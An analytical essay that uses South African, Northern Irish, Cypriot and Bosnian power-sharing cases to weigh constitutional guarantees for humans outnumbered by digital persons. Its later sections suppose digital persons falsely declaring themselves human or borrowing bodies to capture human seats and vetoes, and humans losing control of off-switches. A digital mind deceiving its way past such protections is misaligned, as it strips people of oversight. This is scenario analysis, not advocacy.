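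The leading case, *Minister of Finance v. Van Heerden* (2004), concerned the pensions of members of parliament. Parliament made larger pension contributions for most members first elected in 1994 than for those who had served under apartheid and already had generous pensions. Frans van Heerden, a former National Party member, complained of unfair discrimination. The Constitutional Court ruled against him, although some of the new members were white and a few of the old ones were not. It asked whether the measure was aimed at people disadvantaged by past discrimination, whether its design was likely to help them and whether it promoted equality. It also said that a remedial measure must not harm those it excludes so substantially and unduly that it threatens the constitution's long-term goals.

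Individuals can still lose a lot. Renate Barnard, a white police captain, was rated the best candidate for the same promotion in both 2005 and 2006, but the police left the post empty because white officers were already over-represented at that rank. The Constitutional Court ruled for the police in 2014.

Digital persons could make a very similar claim. If humans had made them work without pay, barred them from owning anything and deleted those who complained, they would become citizens with no property and few contacts. Becoming the majority would not fix this. They could reasonably ask for a share of the hardware they ran on, preference in some jobs, or a fund financed by the companies that had profited from their labour. These would also be asymmetric rights, held by digital persons.

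A majority mostly does not need special rights, because it can pass the laws it wants. This explains why South Africa's clause permits such measures but does not require them. A poor majority does, however, need the constitution to leave it free to act. An equality clause that banned every distinction between citizens, or a human veto over all property law, would take that freedom away.

Copying makes it harder to decide who should benefit from a remedy for past injustice. A black South African born in 2000 never lived under apartheid but may well have grown up in a poor township because of it. A digital person created last week by a rich emulation might have inherited a fortune and no disadvantage. If every copy qualified, people could also make copies to collect the benefits. A law could limit the remedy to minds that people once owned, or give each lineage of copies one share to divide.

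The court's concern about undue harm also matters much more when the excluded group is 1% of citizens and needs food. A tax on human-owned data centres could pay for a great deal of compensation without threatening anyone's life. Taking the wheat fields would be a far more harmful remedy, even if the fields were worth less money.

### Safety as the price of giving up power

Supporters of the Zimbabwean and South African guarantees can argue that a ruling group may give up power only if it expects to be safe afterwards. This practical argument does not depend on white people deserving special rights. If the group has an army and fears revenge, refusing it any guarantee may mean years of war. The Rhodesian war had already killed more than 20,000 people by most estimates, so reserving 20 seats for seven years was a small concession to help end it. In South Africa, de Klerk put the negotiations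 to a whites-only referendum in March 1992, and 69% voted to continue. The result could well have been different if the ANC had promised to seize white people's homes.

The practical argument gives a majority a good reason to agree to guarantees, but it does not show that the minority is entitled to them. A family may likewise be right to pay a ransom although the kidnapper has no right to the money. The argument is strongest when the rulers are most dangerous, and it would not have supported any guarantees for the Ndebele. Because it is a reason for bargaining, it loses its force once the rulers have disarmed, whereas a claim of justice would be as strong for a defeated group as for an armed one.

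Former rulers are owed some of what they ask for, whatever their bargaining power. White South Africans who feared massacre or expulsion were asking for rights that everyone has, and they would have been owed those rights even if they had surrendered unconditionally. They had no such claim to extra seats or a veto over the economy, and could only bargain for them. Humans negotiating over digital persons' off-switches could sort their demands in the same way. They would be owed air, food and freedom from revenge however badly they had behaved, but a fifth of the legislature would be a concession made to them in exchange for handing over the switches peacefully.

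A bargain can also create new claims of justice. Many white farmers in Zimbabwe bought their land after independence, often with a certificate stating that the government did not want it. When the government later took these farms without paying, it wronged people who had relied on its word, regardless of what their grandparents had done. Humans who gave up the off-switches in return for a promise would have a similar claim, at least against the digital persons who made the promise.

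Guarantees can also fail as bargains if they are too generous to the minority. If humans insisted on terms that left digital persons poor and nearly powerless for a century, the digital majority might sign only because it had no choice, and abandon the agreement as soon as it could. The humans would then have disarmed in exchange for very little. A modest guarantee that most digital citizens could regard as fair would give humans less on paper but would be more likely to last.

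## Northern Ireland's minority veto and how it was used

In 1998, after 30 years of conflict that killed more than 3,500 people, Northern Ireland gave each of its two main communities the kind of lasting veto that South Africa's National Party had failed to get. Unionists, who are mostly Protestant, want to stay in the United Kingdom, and nationalists, who are mostly Catholic, want a united Ireland. Either side can stop almost any measure in the regional legislature, the Northern Ireland Assembly, through a procedure called a petition of concern. How they have used it gives some idea of what humans might do with a veto that covered everything.

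### Lijphart's theory

Arend Lijphart developed the theory behind such vetoes from the history of the Netherlands. For much of the twentieth century, Dutch Catholics, Protestants and socialists had their own schools, newspapers, unions and parties and rarely mixed, but their leaders governed together peacefully. Lijphart concluded that cooperation among leaders could keep a divided country stable even if their followers stayed apart.

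Arend Lijphart's *Democracy in Plural Societies* (1977) names four elements of consociation: a grand coalition of the groups' leaders, proportionality in seats and public jobs, autonomy for each group in matters such as schools, and a mutual veto over decisions that threaten a group's vital interests. The American politician John C. Calhoun had defended a minority veto long before. *Majority rule versus democracy in deeply divided societies* (2007) calls the veto "negative minority rule". The veto lets a group block a law but not pass one.

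Lijphart expected groups to use their vetoes rarely, for reasons quoted in McCulloch's *The Use and Abuse of Veto Rights in Power-Sharing Systems* (2017). A group that blocks too much invites the others to do the same, and everyone can see that constant blocking would paralyse the government. A veto also makes a group feel safe, so the group has less need to use it.

He thought consociation was most likely to work in a small country with a few groups of similar size, none of them a majority. A common foreign threat, shared loyalties, small economic differences between groups and a tradition of compromise would also help. He considered none of these conditions strictly necessary, but humans and digital persons in the world of the fusion vote would be far from equal in size.

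### Horowitz's objection

Donald Horowitz, an American political scientist, doubted that leaders would cooperate just because a constitution put them in the same cabinet. A politician who depends entirely on one group's votes has to fear a rival from that group who promises to be tougher. Guaranteed offices and vetoes do not remove this fear and may reward the toughest candidate.

Horowitz preferred election rules that give politicians a reason to seek votes outside their own group. Under the alternative vote, for example, voters rank the candidates. The last-placed candidate drops out and that candidate's ballots pass to the voters' next choices, and this repeats until somebody has more than half the votes. A candidate who needs second preferences from the other community has a good reason not to insult it. Lijphart replied that there was little evidence for this effect, and that minorities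 want their own representatives rather than the more moderate members of the majority.

Fiji adopted the alternative vote in 1997, partly because of Horowitz's arguments. The first government elected under it had been in office for a year when George Speight took it hostage in an armed coup, but the coup is poor evidence about how well the voting system worked.

Horowitz's approach would do little for humans if they were 1% of the electorate, because a digital party would need their second preferences only in a very close contest.

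### How a petition of concern works

Members of the Assembly register as unionist, nationalist or other when they take their seats. Most measures need only a simple majority. But if 30 members sign a petition of concern against a measure, it needs cross-community support, which it can get in either of two ways:

- more than half of all members voting, including more than half of the unionists and more than half of the nationalists
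- at least 60% of all members voting, including at least 40% of the unionists and 40% of the nationalists

The 2022 election returned 37 unionists, 35 nationalists and 18 others. If all the nationalists, all the others and 14 unionists supported a bill, it would have 67 of the 90 votes, almost three-quarters. The remaining 23 unionists could still defeat it after a petition, because only 38% of unionists would have backed it, short of the required 40%.

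Petitions also take influence away from people who belong to neither community. If each of the three groups voted as a bloc, any two could normally pass a bill, so the 18 others would have as much influence as the 37 unionists. After a petition, a bill needs the support of both unionists and nationalists, who together already have enough votes to pass it, so the others would have no influence. In a society that gave vetoes to a human bloc and a digital bloc, an uploaded person who refused to join either might end up in the same position.

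Members choose their own designation, which they can do tactically. In November 2001 three members of the Alliance Party, which belongs to neither community, registered as unionists so that David Trimble could be re-elected First Minister. Members may now change designation only if they change party. Humans could not rely on a rule like that, because a digital majority could elect members who called themselves human from the start. Someone would have to check that members who designated themselves as human were human.

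### What the parties used it for

Members tabled seven petitions before Britain suspended the Assembly in 2002. Between 2007 and 2011, by McCulloch's count, they tabled 33 on 21 subjects, and between 2011 and 2016 they tabled 118 on 33 subjects. The Detail's *Stormont's petition of concern used 115 times in five years* counts 115 on 31 subjects for the last period. The increase looks less dramatic given that a petition can target a single clause. In The Detail's count, 14 pieces of legislation accounted for 84% of the petitions.

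The Democratic Unionist Party (DUP), the largest unionist party, signed 86 of the 115 petitions of concern, 82 of them without any other party's support. The two main nationalist parties, Sinn Féin and the SDLP, each signed 29. The DUP signed more because it had 38 seats and could reach the required 30 signatures alone. Sinn Féin had 29 seats, and BBC News' *Petitions of concern* describes how it failed to block a bill on political advisers because the SDLP would not supply the missing signature. Since Sinn Féin needed another party's help to retaliate, the DUP had less of the fear of retaliation that Lijphart had expected to restrain each group.

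McCulloch views the system more favourably than its reputation would suggest. She sorted the 33 subjects of the petitions from 2011 to 2016 and found that about 70% (roughly 23) concerned things that other countries' constitutions list as vital interests of ethnic groups, such as Irish-language schooling or the Union flag on driving licences. Another 12% (roughly 4) concerned equality issues that did not inherently divide the communities, and 18% (roughly 6) seemed merely partisan.

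Counting subjects rather than petitions makes the parties' record look better, however, because welfare reform is one subject but attracted 48 petitions, or about 41% of the total by McCulloch's figures. Poor unionists and poor nationalists had much the same interest in welfare payments. The DUP used petitions to protect the bill from amendments, and Sinn Féin, the SDLP and the Greens then used them to block the bill itself. The 70% figure also depends on McCulloch's own judgement about what each petition was for, since the parties rarely claimed in debate to be defending a vital interest, and the members she interviewed were reluctant to list any.

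The best-known case is the same-sex marriage vote of November 2015, the Assembly's fifth on the subject and the first that supporters won. The count was 53 to 52 according to The Detail, or 53 to 51 according to Church Times' *Northern Ireland Assembly blocks gay-marriage vote* (2015). But the DUP had tabled a petition, and the motion failed because most unionists opposed it. A DUP member told McCulloch that traditional marriage was a vital interest for most people in both communities. If so, one community hardly needed a veto to protect that interest from the other. The motion's failure hurt gay couples, a smaller minority found in both communities, who had no veto of their own.

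Parties also used petitions to protect their own members from punishment. Douglas Bain, who investigated complaints against Assembly members, said that five had been found guilty of misconduct since he took office in 2012, and that petitions had blocked any sanction against three of them. One was a Sinn Féin member whom police had warned after he rode on the bonnet of a police Land Rover.

Alex Schwartz, a law lecturer at Queen's University Belfast, found that the Northern Ireland Assembly had passed 86 laws since 2007, only 15 fewer than the Scottish Parliament, which has no minority veto. This is fairly good evidence against the charge that the veto paralysed the Assembly, although the count leaves out any laws that ministers never proposed because they expected a petition.

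The UK Parliament eventually settled the two biggest disputes. It legislated for welfare reform after the parties reached a deal in late 2015, and its 2019 legislation brought same-sex marriage to Northern Ireland in January 2020. Humans and digital persons who shared a planet would have no higher parliament to break a deadlock.

### Reforms and the position in 2026

In 2017 the Assembly shrank from 108 seats to 90, but the threshold stayed at 30 signatures. The DUP won 28 seats that year and could no longer petition alone (The Irish News, 2017). In 2020 the parties agreed to use petitions only in exceptional circumstances and as a last resort, according to the UK government's *First Report on the Use of the Petition of Concern Mechanism*. A 2022 UK law then required signatures from at least two parties and a 14-day pause before the vote.

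These reforms have not limited petitions to matters that divide the communities. agendaNi's *Unionists veto EU observer status motion* reports that in January 2026 a DUP-led petition defeated a motion in favour of observer status at the European Parliament. The SDLP's *O’Toole* criticises the use of a petition against a non-binding motion, and says the Assembly had still not written the 2022 reforms into its own rules.

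In June unionists petitioned against raising the age of criminal responsibility from 10 to 14 for all but the most serious crimes. NI4Kids' *Stormont Petition of Concern Delays Vote on Raising Age of Criminal Responsibility* lists the signatories as the DUP, the smaller Traditional Unionist Voice and four members of the Ulster Unionist Party. The petition delayed the vote until after 29 June, according to the Irish Examiner's *Delay to vote on age of criminal responsibility after Northern Ireland incidents*.

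McCulloch had expected a petition that needed more than one party to be more likely to concern a vital interest. Three parties backed this one, yet it is hard to see how prosecuting 12-year-olds threatens unionists as a community. Parties from the same bloc often share opinions unrelated to the bloc's survival. The petition still needed the four Ulster Unionist signatures, and Slugger O'Toole's *One Bill, Three Stories, Zero Changes* (2026) notes that the party's other four members did not sign, so the rule at least gave a few moderates a choice.

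In November the Assembly's procedures committee proposed new rules to match the 2022 law. They would provide for a committee to examine a petition during the 14 days, and would limit successive petitions tabled to prolong the delay. The Northern Ireland Assembly's *Assembly Committee on Procedures Brings Forward New Procedures on Petitions of Concern* describes the statement that could accompany a petition as optional, so a party could go on blocking bills without giving a reason.

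The parties also have a cruder veto, which is to withdraw from office. The First Minister and deputy First Minister come from different communities, and neither can stay in office without the other. Walkouts and suspensions have left Northern Ireland without a working power-sharing government for roughly ten of the 26 years after December 1999. In October 2026 the three main unionist parties backed a motion of no confidence in the First Minister, Michelle O'Neill of Sinn Féin (The Irish Times, *Three unionist parties back motion of no confidence in Michelle O’Neill*, 2026). Removing her by a vote would take nationalist support. Later that month two DUP politicians urged their party to withdraw its deputy First Minister instead (The Irish Times, *Second DUP politician calls for collapse of Stormont to force Michelle O’Neill*, 2026).

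### Cyprus from 1960 to 1963

Northern Ireland's arrangements have survived, with interruptions, for more than 25 years, while those of Cyprus lasted three. When Cyprus became independent of Britain in 1960, about 77% of its people were Greek Cypriots and 18% were Turkish Cypriots. Many Greek Cypriots had wanted union with Greece and many Turkish Cypriots had wanted partition, but Britain, Greece and Turkey agreed on a constitution that ruled out both.

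| Institution in the 1960 constitution | Turkish Cypriot share |
|---|---|
| Population | 18% |
| Cabinet | 3 of 10 ministers |
| House of Representatives | 15 of 50 seats |
| Civil service | 30% |
| Army | 40% |

The president was a Greek Cypriot and the vice-president a Turkish Cypriot, and either could veto decisions on foreign affairs, defence and security. Laws on taxes, municipalities and elections needed separate majorities of the Greek and Turkish members who voted, so eight of the 15 Turkish members could stop any tax.

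Greek Cypriots resented how posts were shared out and were slow to fill the civil service quota. In 1961 Turkish Cypriot legislators responded by refusing to renew the tax laws on the government's terms, which left the republic without an agreed income tax. The vice-president, Fazıl Küçük, vetoed a plan for an army of mixed units because he wanted separate ones. The army never took shape as the constitution intended, and both communities built up irregular forces. They also quarrelled over whether the main towns should have separate Greek and Turkish councils. In April 1963 the constitutional court ruled against each side's attempt to settle that question on its own, and the court's neutral president, a German, resigned soon afterwards.

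That November, President Makarios proposed 13 amendments that would have abolished the vetoes and separate majorities and cut the Turkish Cypriots' share of posts to match their share of the population. Turkey rejected them. Fighting began in December and killed hundreds of people, most of them Turkish Cypriots. The Turkish Cypriot ministers and legislators left the government or were kept out of it, and Greek Cypriots ran the republic without them.

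McCulloch mentions Cyprus as a place where an overly restrictive veto may have helped bring down power-sharing. The tax dispute there suggests a different lesson, that a veto limited to listed subjects is narrow only if those subjects are narrow. The Turkish Cypriots had no great objection to income tax, but they could block it to gain leverage on other issues because a government needs revenue for everything it does. Similarly, humans who could block the budget until they got their way on schools or land would have something close to a general veto.

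The majority's conduct mattered at least as much. It had promised Turkish Cypriots 30% of civil service posts and did not deliver them quickly, so they used their veto, the only tool they had. But the veto could not make officials hire anyone. Humans would have the same difficulty if a legislature did not fund cooling for their cities, because their power to block harmful laws would not let them compel spending.

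### The arithmetic of a two-bloc veto

Suppose a law needs the consent of both a human bloc and a digital bloc, and each bloc is united. The Shapley–Shubik index measures a bloc's power by how often its agreement turns a proposal into law, treating every order of agreement as equally likely. Here the second bloc to agree turns the proposal into law, and each bloc comes second in half the orders, so each holds half the power whatever its size.

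Divide each half by the number of people who share it. With H humans and D digital persons, a human's share is 1/(2H) and a digital person's is 1/(2D), so

human share ÷ digital share = D / H

In the fusion vote scenario, each human would have 100 times a digital person's share. The formula for reserved seats gives the same ratio if humans hold half the seats, and a quarter of that if they hold a fifth. By the same calculation, each Turkish Cypriot in Cyprus had about 4.3 times a Greek Cypriot's share on any matter that needed both communities' consent. If the number of digital persons doubled every year, each human would have more than 100,000 times a digital person's share within ten years.

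The ratio overstates what humans could achieve, because a veto only preserves existing law. If the law already allowed unlimited fusion plants, humans could not use their veto to stop them, and the digital bloc could veto a limit. A constitution would therefore have to set the limit first and require both blocs' consent to relax it.

The ratio also holds only if humans agree with one another. Under Northern Ireland's 40% rule, just over 60% of human voters, about 6 billion people or 0.6% of all citizens, could block a measure that everyone else supported. A minority that small should have to show that something important is at stake.

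Northern Ireland's threshold of 30 signatures would not protect humans if they held only 1% of seats. In a 90-seat legislature they would have one member, who would need 29 digital colleagues to sign a petition. This requirement would prevent frivolous petitions, but humans could not use the procedure when they had no digital allies, which is when they would need it most.

### A general veto and a closed list

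Members can use Northern Ireland's veto against almost anything by bringing a petition. The alternative is a closed list of protected matters, with a court to decide whether a measure falls within it. North Macedonia's list covers language, education, culture, symbols and local government. McCulloch notes that Schwartz would limit Northern Ireland's veto to language, culture and symbols, the legacy of the conflict, and the power-sharing rules themselves. By her count, a court that confined petitions to vital interests would have rejected the petitions on about 10 of the 33 subjects, including same-sex marriage and welfare reform.

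She still prefers a general veto, provided that its users must give reasons and enough members must sign, mainly because a list will leave gaps. A planned road between Derry and Dublin has obvious national significance in Northern Ireland because it improves the connection to the Irish capital, even though it sounds like ordinary infrastructure. She also points out that the strongest party may write the list, and that general vetoes are not always overused. Belgium's language groups have a general right to suspend a bill, and by 2017 they had used it only twice. But that right only delays a bill, so it is weaker evidence for letting a group block one permanently.

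Gaps would also be a problem in a list of measures that require human consent. A list that mentioned only fusion plants would not cover a ring of solar panels in orbit that dimmed the sun. But the list would be easier to write than Belfast's, because people can measure temperature and oxygen, unlike a threat to unionism. It could therefore name effects instead of projects, for example by requiring human consent for any measure likely to change the Earth's average temperature by more than half a degree, make the air harmful to breathe or cut the food supply below what humans need. Changes to the list should also require human consent.

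A general veto would cover every law that might harm humans, but the Assembly's record suggests that humans would sometimes use it to block laws on digital persons' wages or deletion. Most human politicians would have strong opinions about such laws, and some would be friends with data centre owners affected by them.

A list of protected interests depends on who decides whether a measure affects one of them. Courts can decide this, as Bosnia's Constitutional Court had done in nine disputes by 2013, finding a vital interest at stake in four. The Cypriot court had one Greek Cypriot judge, one Turkish Cypriot judge and a foreign president with no stake in the result. A society of humans and digital persons would have no obvious outsider to fill that third seat. A panel with equal numbers of humans and digital persons could deadlock, so the constitution would have to say what happens in a tie.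 If the measure would heat the planet, it seems right for a tie to block it, because a delay would deprive the digital side of some energy, while a mistake could kill every human.

### Groups that can multiply

Lijphart wrote about groups whose sizes changed slowly. Unionists went from 58 of 108 seats in 1998 to 37 of 90 in 2022, a large change for Northern Ireland, but one that took a generation. *Unionists have begun to think of themselves as a minority* (Emerson, 2026) describes the adjustment. Slow change gives each side a reason to respect the other's veto, because it may need its own one day. A digital majority that could double every year would not have that reason.

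Copying would affect the four elements of consociation differently. Under proportionality, humans' 1% of the posts would shrink to about 0.001% after the digital population doubled ten more times. A few human ministers in a grand coalition could advise but would lose every cabinet vote. Autonomy would still let humans run their own schools, but it would not let them control the atmosphere, which they would share with digital persons.

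Digital persons could not overcome a human veto by copying themselves, because a bloc gains no extra power by growing. Humans would therefore have one less reason to demand limits on copying, though rival digital parties would still have their own reasons to create more voters.

Digital persons could also divide into groups, and a lineage of a billion copies might come to see itself as a people and ask for a veto like the humans'. If every law needed the consent of ten groups, and each independently accepted 80% of proposals, only about 11% would pass, compared with 64% for two groups. A society could decide whether to grant the veto by asking what the lineage needed protection from, since it could not easily refuse merely because the lineage was new. That question is also a better test of whether humans should have a veto.

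The harder problem is whether humans and digital persons would continue to need each other. Slugger O'Toole's *SDLP Motion on 'Equalising' First Minister titles* (2026) reports that Jonathan Buckley of the DUP told the Assembly in March 2026 that any party can walk away, whatever the rules say. This threat works for both sides in Northern Ireland because neither can form a government alone. It did not work for both sides in Cyprus, where the Greek Cypriots carried on governing once the Turkish Cypriots were gone. Turkey, which had a treaty right to intervene, invaded in 1974 after a Greek-backed coup, and the island has been divided ever since. Humans would have no outside power like Turkey to intervene for them.

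While humans owned the hardware and could switch it off, digital leaders would need their cooperation, and consociation might work much as Lijphart described. Once humans lost that control, they might walk out of the government and find that it could run without them and had no need to bring them back. Their veto would then last only as long as digital persons chose to respect it, which is another reason to limit what it costs them. If protecting the Earth's surface meant putting the fusion plants in orbit at a cost of 0.1% of digital income, a modest sense of fairness might be enough for digital persons to keep the promise.

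## Bosnia's citizens who belong to no protected group

Members of the Northern Ireland Assembly who belong to neither community lose influence whenever somebody tables a petition of concern, but they can still win seats. Bosnia and Herzegovina, a former Yugoslav republic of about 3.5 million people, goes further by barring citizens who belong to none of its three main peoples from the presidency and the upper house of parliament. Several of these citizens have taken Bosnia to the European Court of Human Rights and won. A constitution that reserved offices for humans would also need a rule about who counted as human, and any such rule would leave some people out.

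### The Dayton constitution

From 1992 to 1995, Bosniaks (who are mostly Muslim), Croats and Serbs fought a war in Bosnia in which at least 100,000 people died or disappeared. An annex to the peace agreement negotiated near Dayton, Ohio, became the country's constitution. It divides Bosnia into two entities with wide powers. Most Bosniaks and Croats live in the Federation of Bosnia and Herzegovina, and most Serbs live in Republika Srpska. The constitution names Bosniaks, Croats and Serbs as "constituent peoples" and calls everyone else "Others". The Others include Roma, Jews and people who decline to name a group, sometimes because their parents came from different ones.

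The presidency has three members. Voters in the Federation elect a Bosniak and a Croat, and voters in Republika Srpska elect a Serb. The entities' legislatures choose the members of the upper house, the House of Peoples, which has five delegates from each people. Every law needs the approval of both the House of Peoples and the House of Representatives, which has no ethnic requirement.

The constitution does not define a Bosniak, a Croat or a Serb. The European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Sejdić and Finci v. Bosnia and Herzegovina* (2009) explains that people in Yugoslavia had classified themselves, with no test of language or religion and no need for the group to accept them. The drafters at Dayton apparently assumed this would continue. Candidates may decline to declare a group, but under the election law they then give up any office that requires a declaration.

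In the 2013 census, Others made up 3.7% of the population, or about 131,000 people. Roughly 257,000 more belonged to a constituent people but lived in the wrong entity, such as Serbs in the Federation. Together the two groups made up about 11% of the population.

### The vital interest veto

Any three of a people's five delegates in the House of Peoples can declare that a proposal would destroy a vital interest of their people. The proposal then needs a majority of the voting delegates from each of the three peoples. If most of another people's delegates object to the declaration, a commission of one Bosniak, one Croat and one Serb has five days to resolve the dispute. If the commission fails, the Constitutional Court reviews whether the veto followed the proper procedure. In 2004 the court also examined the reasons for vetoing a law on higher education, accepting one argument and rejecting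 another.

A presidency member outvoted by the other two has a similar power. The member has three days to declare that the decision harms a vital interest, and two-thirds of the relevant legislators from the member's entity or people must confirm this within ten days.

The Venice Commission, which advises European governments on constitutional law, complained in 2005 that Bosnia's constitution left "vital interest" undefined. It worried more about proposals that were never put to a vote because people expected a veto than about the vetoes delegates used. It recommended a strict definition, centred on language, education and culture.

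### The candidates who won

Dervo Sejdić, who is Roma, monitored Roma issues for an international mission, and Jakob Finci, who is Jewish, was Bosnia's ambassador to Switzerland. Neither could stand for the presidency or the House of Peoples, although the law would have let either man call himself a Serb.

In December 2009 the European Court of Human Rights ruled for the applicants by 14 votes to 3 on the House of Peoples and by 16 to 1 on the presidency. It treated ethnic discrimination as a form of racial discrimination, which a state can justify only on the strictest reading of the rules. The judges repeated an earlier holding that a modern democracy cannot justify treating people differently solely or decisively because of their ethnic origin. They accepted that a state may treat groups differently to correct real inequalities between them, and that Bosnia did not have to give up power-sharing.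 But they found the exclusion disproportionate because there were ways to share power without excluding all the Others.

Azra Zornić, from Sarajevo, refused to declare any ethnic group and described herself as a citizen of Bosnia and Herzegovina. She did not belong to a minority that the constitution had overlooked, but in *Zornić v. Bosnia and Herzegovina* (2014), the Strasbourg court found that her exclusion was discriminatory too. It called for a system in which every citizen could stand for these offices regardless of ethnic affiliation.

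Ilijaz Pilav declared himself a Bosniak, one of the protected groups, but he lived in Srebrenica, in Republika Srpska, where voters could elect only a Serb to the presidency. The election authorities rejected his candidacy in 2006, and Bosnia's Constitutional Court accepted the restriction as justified "at this moment". Although he could have qualified by moving to the Federation, the Strasbourg court ruled for him in *Pilav v. Bosnia and Herzegovina* (2016), because his ethnic origin and place of residence together excluded him.

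### The voter who lost

Slaven Kovačević, a political scientist in Sarajevo, complained as a voter. He wanted to be able to vote for any candidate, whatever their ethnicity or entity. In August 2023 a chamber of seven judges ruled for him by six votes to one. The Grand Chamber, a panel of 17 judges, declared his case inadmissible in June 2025.

One reason was his conduct. The European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Kovačević v. Bosnia and Herzegovina* (2025) describes unsupported accusations he made against the Court's president. It also describes a printout he sent the judges from Sarajevo City Council's website, on which the space for his ethnicity was blank. He did not tell them that the council had removed the word "Croat" six days earlier at his request. The judges considered the printout deceptive, though they did not object to his keeping his ethnicity private. They found by 16 votes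 to 1 that he had abused the right to apply, according to Verfassungsblog's *Not a Curtain Drop, but an Abuse of Rights*.

The other reason, which matters more for voters in general, was that a voter must show a sufficiently direct link between the electoral rules and some harm to himself. Kovačević had mainly argued that the whole system should change, and the Court does not hear complaints about the law in the abstract. A critical article on Verfassungsblog (2025) asks whether the Court will still examine second chambers strictly. The ruling did not overturn the earlier judgments, because those concerned people who wanted to stand for office.

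Bosnia has been very slow to obey the Court's judgments. The Council of Europe's Committee of Ministers, which supervises compliance, found in March 2025 that Bosnia had still not made the required changes to its constitution and election law. By then the country had held four general elections under rules the Court had found discriminatory. The Committee warned that little time remained to make the changes before the 2026 elections.

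The veto helps explain the delay. A constitutional amendment needs two-thirds support in the House of Representatives and must pass the House of Peoples, where three delegates can invoke their people's vital interest. Those with the most to gain from reform have no delegates there. If humans had a veto over changes to the definition of "human", a person wrongly excluded would similarly depend on the group's members to admit them.

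### The defence that the arrangement ended a war

Bosnia's government argued in Strasbourg that the arrangement had ended one of the most destructive conflicts in recent European history, and that the country was not ready for simple majority rule. This defence is serious, because the three peoples had armies and each wanted a guarantee that the other two could not govern against it. According to accounts the Court cited, the mediators at Dayton accepted the ethnic rules reluctantly. They suspected that the rules violated human rights, so they gave the European Convention on Human Rights priority over all other law so that the rules could be phased out later.

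The Court accepted that restoring peace had been a legitimate aim in 1995, but said conditions had since changed. In 2005 the former enemies had handed their forces over to a single professional army. Bosnia had since joined NATO's Partnership for Peace, signed an agreement with the European Union and amended its constitution for the first time. It had also promised to bring its election law into line with European standards.

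Judge Giovanni Bonello disagreed, doubting that judges in Strasbourg could tell when old hatreds had faded. He pointed out that the Court had let states restrict electoral rights for much less serious reasons, such as a candidate not meeting a residence requirement, and he refused to endorse a court that "sows ideals and harvests massacre". Judge Ljiljana Mijović, who agreed with the ruling on the presidency but not on the House of Peoples, noted that more than 1.2 million people had not returned to their pre-war homes and that schools still separated children by ethnicity.

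Bonello had a point about the limits of judicial foresight. In 2022 the European Parliament described Bosnia as facing its greatest instability since the war, but the ethnic rules were still in force. It is hard to see how keeping Sejdić off the ballot made anyone safer, since Roma had not been a party to the war. The defence explains why Bosniaks, Croats and Serbs each wanted a share of power far better than why everyone else was excluded from it.

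Including the Others without upsetting the balance among the three constituent peoples takes care. One Venice Commission proposal would allow no more than one member of the presidency from any constituent people or from the Others. But the presidency would have only three seats, so if a Roma candidate won one, one of the three peoples would have no member. The Commission preferred a single president with very limited powers, elected by parliament, and a veto exercised by members of the House of Representatives. This would protect the three peoples without excluding everyone else from a whole chamber.

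A peace agreement between humans and digital persons could have the same defect. Its negotiators would probably represent organic humans who controlled the off-switches and digital persons who wanted to be free of that control. People who were partly organic and partly digital might have no delegation. The agreement could reduce the danger by having its membership rule lapse on a set date unless the legislature renewed it. Bosnia's rule has no end date, so the people it excludes have to wait for an amendment.

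### Four people in a mixed society

Suppose a constitution modelled on Dayton created a presidency with one human and one digital member, and an upper house with equal numbers of each. Only people living in organic bodies could fill the human places.

A woman who uploaded her mind at 60 would be in something like Pilav's position. She might still think of herself as human and share her old neighbours' politics, but she would live in a data centre, where nobody qualified for the places reserved for humans. She would need a new body to qualify, whereas Pilav would only have had to move house.

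A man whose doctors had replaced most of his diseased brain with electronics would be closer to Sejdić and Finci, because each protected group might regard him as belonging to the other. Blodgett-Ford (2021), in *Human Enhancements and Voting*, expects that societies will treat moderately enhanced people as "still human" but may challenge the voting rights of people they see as "beyond human". That line depends on how others see the person. This man would still have lungs and a stomach, so the heat from the fusion plants would kill him too.

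Some humans would take Zornić's view. A schoolteacher with an entirely organic body might think the division between humans and digital persons is a bad basis for politics and refuse to register as either. If the law treated her refusal as a waiver, she would have to endorse the division by registering before she could stand for office and argue against it.

A digital daughter raised by human parents could face Kovačević's problem. She could vote only for the digital member of the presidency, but she might prefer a human candidate who promised to look after her parents' town. If she complained as a voter, under the Grand Chamber's approach she would have to show how the rule had harmed her in particular. If she wanted to hold a human seat herself, her case would be more like Sejdić and Finci's.

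Reserving only some of the places would help all four of them. If humans had a fifth of the seats in a chamber and the rest were open to everyone, the man with the artificial brain could stand for one of the open seats. If the law reserved the rest for digital persons, he might not be eligible for any seat.

### Three membership rules

A law could define humans by descent, by their present bodies or by what they call themselves. Each rule fails at least one of these people, and digital persons who want human rights for political reasons could abuse any of them.

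| Membership rule | Person it could wrongly exclude | How digital persons could exploit it |
|---|---|---|
| Descent from human parents | The digital daughter | Copy an uploaded human, since every copy could claim the same parents |
| Living in an organic body | The uploaded woman | Borrow bodies for the day of registration |
| Self-declaration | The schoolteacher who refuses to register | Declare themselves human |

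Copying undermines descent, which looks like the hardest of the three to fake. If the law counted the uploaded woman as her parents' child, it would be hard to justify not counting an exact copy of her. One upload who doubled 34 times would have about 17 billion copies, more than all the organic humans in the world of the fusion vote. The law could exclude copies, but it would then have to decide which of two identical people was the original. Blodgett-Ford adds that gene editing may let people change the ancestry their bodies display, which could make ancestry an artificial basis for deciding who votes. She allows that ancestry might still matter to the self-determination of a group with a shared identity, such as an indigenous tribe.

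A bodily test is easier to check because a doctor can examine the applicant, so mass declarations on paper would achieve nothing. But a billion digital persons could still register using a million organic bodies if a thousand minds took turns in each. The test would therefore have to establish whether the applicant depended on the body or only occupied it temporarily. The law would also need to specify how much of a person could be artificial. The man with the electronic brain would qualify under a rule about lungs but not under one about brains.

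Self-declaration is the most respectful rule and much the easiest to exploit. Let H be the number of real humans, D the number of digital persons and f the fraction of digital persons who falsely declare themselves human. The false declarers equal the real humans when

f × D = H, so f = H / D

With 10 billion humans and 1 trillion digital persons, f is 1%. If more than 1% of the digital persons were impostors, they could elect every human representative and waive every human veto. With 10 trillion digital persons, f would be 0.1%, so the protection would become easier to capture as humans became more outnumbered.

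Some AIs that declared themselves human might be sincere, because an AI that had learned nearly everything it knew from human writing could feel human. Bosnia's Constitutional Court, as the government quoted it in *Kovačević*, regards belonging to a people as a subjective right, and people may declare themselves differently from time to time. Requiring existing members to accept each newcomer would keep out impostors, but it would also let the group's leaders turn away dissidents.

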